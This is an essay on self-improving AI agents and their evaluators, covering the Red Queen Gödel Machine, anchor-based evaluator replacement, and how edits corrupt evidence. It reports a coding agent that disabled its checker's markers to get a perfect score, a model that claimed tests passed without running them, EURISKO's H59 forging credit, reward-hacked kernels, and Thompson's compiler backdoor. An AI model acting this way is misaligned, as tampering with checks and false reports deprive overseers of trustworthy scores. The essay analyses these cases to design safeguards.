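The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets agents and their evaluators change together, but uses an anchor to decide whether to replace an evaluator. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it searches by growing a family tree of versions. Each version is a workspace that contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent, which can edit everything in the workspace, including itself. The program that runs the search stays fixed.

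For paper writing, a workspace contains a writer and a reviewer, and the anchor is a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. The program freezes one evaluator, which grades all the task agents until the epoch ends.
2. Meta-agents continue to edit the workspaces, including the evaluators in them. The program tests these challengers on the anchor, but they do not grade task agents yet.
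3. At a checkpoint, the program compares the frozen evaluator with the challengers. It ranks them by a cautious estimate of their anchor score, the 5th percentile of the distribution implied by their results. A challenger takes over only if its estimate is higher than the frozen evaluator's.
4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the statistics for each branch of the tree.

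Freezing the evaluator holds all agents to the same standard within an epoch. The meta-agents see results only from training examples, while replacements are based on results from validation examples. The final agents and evaluators are tested on a further held-out set.

The erasure leaves results from executable tests in place, because no evaluator influenced them. It also leaves the papers and patches themselves, so when the search returns to an older agent, the new evaluator can grade its stored work without the agent having to produce it again. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the previous one, so even if every checkpoint led to re-scoring all earlier work, the total number of re-scorings would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

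Iacob and colleagues also ran the search without erasure. Replacing the evaluator then hardly changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation between before and after was at least 0.90). The old scores outweighed the new ones, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

### How much a replacement can lose

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true score on the anchor and b(e) its estimated score, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the true score. The program picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, so b(new) is at least b(old). Therefore:

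Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The first step allows for the new evaluator's estimate being too high by η, and the last step allows for the old evaluator's estimate being too low by η. If η is 3 points, an old evaluator with a true score of 80 could have an estimate of 77 and be replaced by a new one with a true score of 74.5 and an estimate of 77.5. A single replacement can therefore lower the true score by almost 6 points. If the program re-estimates the scores at each checkpoint, the losses from several replacements can add up.

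If the program instead tests every candidate on the whole anchor and compares exact scores, η is zero and every replacement raises Q, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted papers allows at most 100 replacements. However, an exact score on those 100 papers is still an estimate of how well the evaluator would judge other papers. For an evaluator that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Picking the best of many challengers also inflates the winner's score, as with any reused validation set.

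### Results in coding, paper writing and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a Huxley-Gödel search over hyperagents that never replaces its evaluator. In coding, executable tests provide a reliable score, so the evolving code reviewer only adds a second score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that the resulting coders solved at three levels of effort.

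| Coder | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

On the 28 held-out tasks, the Red Queen search leads the fixed-evaluator search by only two tasks at low and medium effort and one at high effort. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search produced a coder that solved 119 of 166 tasks, compared with 116 for the fixed-evaluator search, and it used fewer tokens. Each result comes from one search per method, so neither lead is strong evidence that the evolving reviewer helped.

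A comparison with five searches per method, on the robot reward task from the hyperagents experiments, changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. The Red Queen method added obstacles to the robot's path as the search progressed. In the final jumping test, all five of its searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the tasks stayed the same. If the methods were equally good, two failures among the ten searches would both fall in the fixed-task group 22% of the time by chance.

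Paper writing has no executable tests, so the search depends on its reviewer. Four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each final writer:

| Reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Sakana prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Published hyperagent reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
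| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much search as the fixed-evaluator writer, but another writer found with nearly the same amount of search as the fixed-evaluator writer averaged 38.8%. The lead also remains without the system's own reviewer, at 43.7% to 25.7%. So the search produced a writer that automated reviewers prefer. The reviewers agreed about which writer was better, but they accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the same papers, so they disagreed about whether its papers were good enough. No human experts assessed the papers.

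In proof writing, the gains mostly disappear under independent grading. Three automated graders scored proofs of 20 olympiad problems out of 7:

| Prover | Average grade | Average without the Red Queen grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed IMO25 prover | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best average over all roles | 3.73 | 3.63 | 45.0% |
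| Red Queen, best at proofs | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The Red Queen agent with the best average over all roles did no better than the agent from the fixed-evaluator search. The Red Queen agent selected for proofs has the highest average grade, but if we exclude the grader that evolved alongside it, its average only matches the hand-designed prover's and it earns full marks less often. Its own grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the hand-designed prover's proofs. We would expect this if the prover had partly adapted to what its own grader scores highly, although that grader gave full marks to only three or four more proofs than the others did.

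Another experiment compared the full system with a control in which provers and graders both evolved but the search kept its original evaluator. The full system's grader matched human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs, compared with 65.7% for the control's grader. The confidence intervals are about ±10 percentage points, so this difference does not show that replacing the evaluator produced a better grader.

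*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also revises a solver and a grader in alternating rounds. On four agent benchmarks, its system did better than systems that improved the solver while keeping the grader fixed.

### Correcting a reviewer that favored AI-written papers

The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that accepted 45% of held-out human papers but 64% to 86% of the AI-written ones, depending on the writer. Fixed reviewers can also stop being useful as guides. In a run that used a different language model and kept the same reviewer throughout, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish better drafts from worse ones.

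To correct this leniency, the Red Queen search collects AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. It then ranks later reviewers by:

½ × (share of good human papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of poor human papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of the collected AI papers rejected)

The reviewer selected this way accepted 32% of human papers, 29% to 31% of papers by the two Red Queen writers, and 10% of papers by the fixed-evaluator writer. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% before the correction. The held-out set had 50 papers that people had accepted and 50 that they had rejected, so these figures imply that the corrected reviewer wrongly rejected 19 papers and wrongly accepted one.

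Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting self-preference. The reviewer became about equally strict with human papers and those by the Red Queen writers, but equal strictness is fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The formula also rewards a reviewer for rejecting every paper in the collection, including any that deserved acceptance. Human experts would have to label a sample of the AI-written papers to establish whether the new reviewer judges them more accurately.

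### What an anchor proves about new work

In coding, tests show which new patches work, so researchers can check whether an evaluator with a higher anchor score also judges new patches better. The DeepSWE anchor contained patches by three other language models. The anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 after the search had replaced its code reviewer three times, and reached 0.48 by the last replacement.

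On the new patches, however, every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of those that failed the tests. On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of working patches, while they accepted 89%. Its average accuracy over the two groups was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers, where 50% is chance. The early gains on the anchor hardly carried over to new patches, and the later gain carried over only partly.

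The search generated its best coder after the third replacement, when the reviewers were still accepting almost everything, so their verdicts contributed little to the coder's lead over the fixed-evaluator search. Some of that lead may come from work on the reviewer that improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed shared code or both agents.

An anchor score measures how well an evaluator agrees with labels, so it doesn't measure the improver value, which depends on the agents that the evaluator helps to produce. Measuring the improver value would take a controlled trial comparing searches guided by the old and new evaluators.

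How well an anchor predicts an evaluator's accuracy on new work depends on how closely that work resembles the anchor. Suppose an evaluator is right on 90% of the anchor, and 60% of the new work is of the same kind. It will be right on about 54% of all new work if it is always wrong about the other 40%, and on about 94% if it is always right about it. More labels of the old kind wouldn't narrow this range, but labeling a few items of the new work after each epoch would, especially items on which the old and new evaluators disagree.

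Labels for new work are expensive, so it would help if a small set of labeled items, or anchor, were enough. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves an evaluator from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. It selects the evaluator for agreement with an anchor of only ten items and for consensus on unlabeled outputs, then audits it on a second, held-out anchor. The audit matters because a search can easily fit ten labels by luck. If the labels are yes or no, a random evaluator has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search over 1,000 independent random evaluators has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does.

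In code generation, database queries and report writing, agents guided by the evolved evaluator gained 88% to 110% as much on held-out tests as agents guided by correct answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the evaluator to its anchor, it collapsed into an uninformative detector. In report writing, the agents learned to exploit the rubric even with an anchor in place. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector repaired the evaluator. A task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs it could decide. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that an evolving evaluator needs outside audits as well as an anchor, and the report-writing result supports this.

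### When experts disagree about the labels

Even experts find it hard to supply trusted labels for some work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals in pairs. Keeping only proposal pairs whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

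Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August 2026, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance. The margin of error is about 10 points, so an agent that replaced its evaluator of research ideas after a five-point gain on these labels might well be acting on noise. Some faults can be detected without labels. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

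Imperfect labels also limit how good an evaluator can appear. If the labels and the researchers who checked them are equally accurate and make independent errors, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. An evaluator with perfect judgment would then score about 87%, and one that scored higher would be matching some of the labels' errors. Filtering has a drawback too, because it keeps the comparisons that experts found clear. An anchor that left out pairs of similar proposals would give little guidance to an agent choosing between them.

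Repeating a comparison with labels from another source can show whether the result depends on the labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) did this for 327 research proposals, using labels derived from decisions at the ICLR machine-learning conference and labels from experts who saw only the proposals. Language models approved 65.3% of the proposals that the conference-based labels marked as unsound and 64.8% of those that the experts did. The conference's decisions may have reflected experimental results that the models could not see, but this is unlikely to explain the models' leniency, since it was about the same under the experts' labels.

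## Edits that corrupt the evidence

An accurate evaluator can still reach the wrong verdict if the agent can change the evidence. An edit may get credit for work that other parts of the system did, or alter the records the evaluator uses. It may also introduce a fault that every later version inherits.

Suppose a coding agent's true success rate stays at 60%. A new debugging tool may look valuable because it labels another tool's repairs as its own. The agent's score may rise to 70% because its log omits failed tests. Or the program that builds each new version may add a line of code that counts unfinished tasks as solved. All later versions then have inflated scores, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal the fault.

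### A heuristic that claimed other heuristics' discoveries

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown trace the limits of its predecessor, AM, which explored mathematics, to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that could look for them because it stored each heuristic as data that other heuristics could examine and modify. The same heuristic could therefore work on a task or on the improver.

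EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 and kept records of how it performed. These records could expose a bad second-order edit. In one case, EURISKO loosened a heuristic by changing AND to OR in the condition that decided when it might be relevant. The new condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics against such edits. Two of those heuristics survived in some form.

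A heuristic called H59 corrupted EURISKO's records of which heuristics had made each discovery. Its worth quickly reached 999, and Lenat's group was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. If a heuristic's worth were the average worth of the discoveries listed under its name, a heuristic that signed only discoveries worth more than 900 would have a worth above 900 without discovering anything.

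Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have edited any safeguard he added. He finally put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. To stop H59, this protected code would have to control which heuristics get credit for a discovery, as well as how much credit each discovery earns.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to eliminate it early, which solved the problem. If EURISKO had started with the others, it could have deleted much of what it had learned.

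EURISKO also exploited a badly designed objective, which is different from taking false credit. In a war game where a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, it designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. They exploited a flaw in the rules, but their wins were recorded accurately, whereas H59 was falsely credited with discoveries.

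Protecting the credit records prevents forgery, but the records still don't show how much each component contributed. A heuristic could play a trivial part in every discovery and legitimately receive credit for all of them. To find out whether it matters, an evaluator has to remove it and run the system again. This takes a lot of effort for heuristics that work on other heuristics. Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because it may require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

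### An agent that removed the markers

In the main experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, agents edited themselves to solve more coding tasks. In a smaller experiment, the goal was to stop false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, the language model behind the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed although it had not run any.

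To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. A hidden function then searched the model's own text for these markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for having no imitations and, only if it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

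The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 114 got a perfect average of 2.0 after two edits. The second edit replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking function then found no markers in the model's text, although the false reports continued. Agent 96, with the second-highest score of 1.67, made real progress by improving the logs and removing false tool results from the model's output.

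The checking function depended on the logging code, so the edit also disabled part of the checker. It was easy to regard the logging code as belonging to the task part, because it ran while the agent was doing its tasks. Agents exploited the score less often when they could not see the checking function, but hiding it was not enough, because they could still edit the evidence it used.

The paper reports that the researchers observed the problem, but not what led them to look for it. A perfect score after two edits would have been a good reason to check. The search had kept a record of every version and its changes, so the researchers could find the responsible edit and read the code it had removed. They could reject agent 114 and continue from its parent or from agent 96. They could also use the record to identify any descendants that had inherited the code without the markers.

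Such a record is useful only if somebody understands what the changes do. A comment in the new code describes the edit as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. A reviewer who did not know about the hidden function could easily have approved it. It would have been safer for a program outside the agent to run the tool calls and keep the log.

This also matters outside experiments, because by 2026 companies were using agents in production, and many coding agents can edit the code that produces their logs.

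### Reward hacking on unseen tasks

AIDE², which rewrites research agents, shows each agent one set of scores and uses a separate, private set to decide which rewrites to keep. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the resulting agents were less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the intended goal. They had the agents write GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), a kind of task the search had not included.

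Each agent tried to write kernels that ran faster than a reference version when tested alone. The researchers then used the kernels in programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the reference when tested alone, but then lost more than half of its speedup during training or crashed. They tested 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, averaging the speedups over three runs. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

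| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking, out of 38 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 | 55% |
| Step 47 | 15 | 39% |
| Step 85 | 12 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 15 | 39% |

If the pairs were independent, the fall from 55% to 32% would be about twice its standard error of 11 points. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. All the discovered agents come from one run of the search, so these results do not show how often such a search would reduce reward hacking.

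The definition can count a kernel as reward hacking even if the agent did nothing to exploit the test. A kernel may be fast in isolation but slow during training because the two settings use memory differently. An agent could also lower its reward hacking rate by finding fewer kernels that are fast in isolation, since only those kernels can count as reward hacking. Reporting the rate among only those kernels, along with the average speedup during training, would help rule this out.

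Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced the rate. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will determine the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions, which may have helped. The agent also has a rule intended to keep it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed this rule on the external benchmarks, it never changed the agent's choice.

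Another change shows how hard it is to keep scoring separate from the agent. For one task, the private scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair also means the agent's code could affect its private score. Scores from before and after the patch may also be less comparable, because a program that once received no credit could now receive credit for the cases it passed.

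### A fault that copies itself into every successor

H59 and agent 114 left evidence in code that people could read, but a fault can also survive after someone removes every trace of it from the source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) demonstrated this with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a binary that a computer can run. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of the security of the Multics operating system.

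The C compiler is written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next. Thompson first gives a harmless example of how information can survive in this process. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognize \v as a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. They write 11 in the compiler's source code, compile the code and install the result. They can then replace 11 with \v in the source, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. The number is no longer in the source code, but every later compiler will still contain it.

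Thompson used the same process to preserve a backdoor:

1. He added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One recognized the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password. The other recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both pieces again.
2. He compiled this source with a normal compiler and installed the result.
3. He removed both pieces from the source code.

Anyone who then compiled the clean source code with the installed compiler would get another compiler with the backdoor. Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program would not reveal the backdoor. Thompson says the same attack could use an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and would be harder to detect at lower levels.

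The attack existed as working code. In *trusting trust code*, Cox (2023) reports that Thompson sent him the backdoor's code, and that he annotated it, published it and ran it on a simulator. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, someone at Bell Labs discovered the backdoor because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. They then rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which stopped the backdoor from being passed on to new versions.

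An improver that writes its own successor could pass on a fault. If the agent edits only a readable harness, the fault would normally appear in the harness's code. It could stay hidden if it were in the language model's weights, a compiled tool, or a program that installs each new version. A controlled trial of the old and new improvers might not detect a fault they share, because it would affect both scores.

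### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in his doctoral dissertation. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler to rebuild the suspected one. Let A be the suspected compiler's binary, s the source code it supposedly came from, and T a different compiler that can translate s. If A was built by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, the test has three steps:

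1. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, X.
2. Compile s with X to produce another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will normally contain different instructions, because T and A translate code differently. But if T works correctly, X should behave as s specifies. When X compiles s, the resulting binary, Y, should therefore be identical to the one an honest version of A would have produced. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y will differ from A, because A took no part in building Y and so Y will lack the backdoor.

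Compiling s with A would not be enough, because an infected A would insert the backdoor again and the result could match A perfectly. To prevent this, the second compiler must translate s correctly without inserting the same backdoor. It may be slow or have unrelated bugs. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, which is less likely if the second compiler has a separate history.

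If Y and A match and these assumptions hold, then A corresponds to s. A may still be unsafe, because if someone wrote a backdoor openly in s, both binaries would contain it and the test would pass. The test is valuable because it makes reading the source code worthwhile again. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the binary, the source or the test conditions, but doesn't prove an attack.

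Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The test showed that the Lisp compiler was corrupted.

The comparison works only if compilation is deterministic, meaning the same compiler always produces the same output from the same source. If a compiler adds the current time to each binary or arranges parts in a random order, Y and A may differ even when neither has been tampered with. Programmers can use a fixed time or remove the randomness before they run the test.

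### Substitutes for an exact match

Learned systems are rarely so repeatable. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two honest improvers may write different edits from the same evidence. Training a neural network twice usually gives different weights, because the starting weights, the order of the data and the rounding can all vary.

When an agent edits a harness, evaluators can still check part of the process exactly. They could record every edit the language model proposes and every decision to accept one. A separately written program could then apply the accepted edits to the original harness and compare the result with the installed version. A match would show that the accepted edits account for every difference between the original harness and the installed one. It would not show that the edits were good or that the language model had no hidden faults.

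For weights, the closest substitute is to compare behavior. Evaluators could train several new models from the same data with independent software, measure how much they differ from one another, and check whether the suspect model falls outside that range. This is much weaker evidence than a matching binary. If a backdoor responds to one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of triggering it. Thompson's backdoor responded to a particular password, so ordinary login tests would almost certainly have missed it.

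Even an exact match would be less informative for a trained model than for a compiler. A model's equivalent of source code is its training program and all its training data, which may be far too large for people to read. If someone had planted the fault in the data, every faithful rebuild would reproduce it.

### What each safeguard can catch

Five common safeguards protect against different parts of these problems.

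| Safeguard | False credit | Altered records | Inherited fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring out of the agent's reach | Prevents it if the credit records are also protected | Prevents it if the original logs are also protected | Misses it unless the tests trigger it |
| Separate scores for search and selection | Helps if the two scores use separate records | Helps if the two scores use separate records | Misses it if both scores do |
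| Readable change logs | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it only in readable code |
| Independent re-runs | Reveal it when the component is left out | Reveal it when outside software keeps the logs | Reveal it only if an independent system rebuilds the agent |
| Rollback | Repairs it after detection | Repairs it after detection | Repairs it if a clean version still exists |

When an agent can edit its own code, the most important protection is keeping everything that affects its score out of its reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent couldn't reach the hidden scoring function, but it could still alter the markers that the function relied on. The robot study's fixed gate had a similar gap, since it blocked forbidden words but let through some of the advice that the block was meant to exclude.

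Separate scores mainly prevent an agent from fitting its work to the score it can see. They would have done little about agent 114 if both scores had used its altered logs. They also can't fix a private score that measures the wrong thing, so it helps to test the agent in its intended setting. Srikanth and colleagues did this by putting the kernels into training programs.

Change logs are useful only if people, or another checker, can understand the changes. While EURISKO was designing fleets, Lenat looked through its results about every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics that seemed invalid. Reviewing edits this way would be hard if a system made thousands of them. Srikanth and colleagues call the agents they discovered complex and difficult to interpret, and are unsure which parts matter. Reviewers can save time by looking first at sudden jumps in score and at edits to logging,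 credit or tests. H59 and agent 114 would both have stood out this way, but an inherited fault may not cause a jump in score.

Independent re-runs provide stronger evidence because they don't rely on the original records. How independent a re-run must be depends on the suspected fault. Running EURISKO again without H59 would test H59's contribution, even on the same computer. Detecting Thompson's backdoor requires a different compiler, because the same one would reproduce it.

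Rollback can't detect any of these faults, and automatic rollback may even preserve them. The success-story algorithm would probably have kept agent 114's edit, because the measured reward went up. Once people have found a fault, they also need to undo its effects. After removing H59, they would have to recalculate the credit it had taken. After restoring agent 114's parent, they would have to repeat any tests whose logs lacked the markers. Restoring old source code would not fix Thompson's compiler. They would need a clean compiler binary to rebuild the login program and every later compiler.
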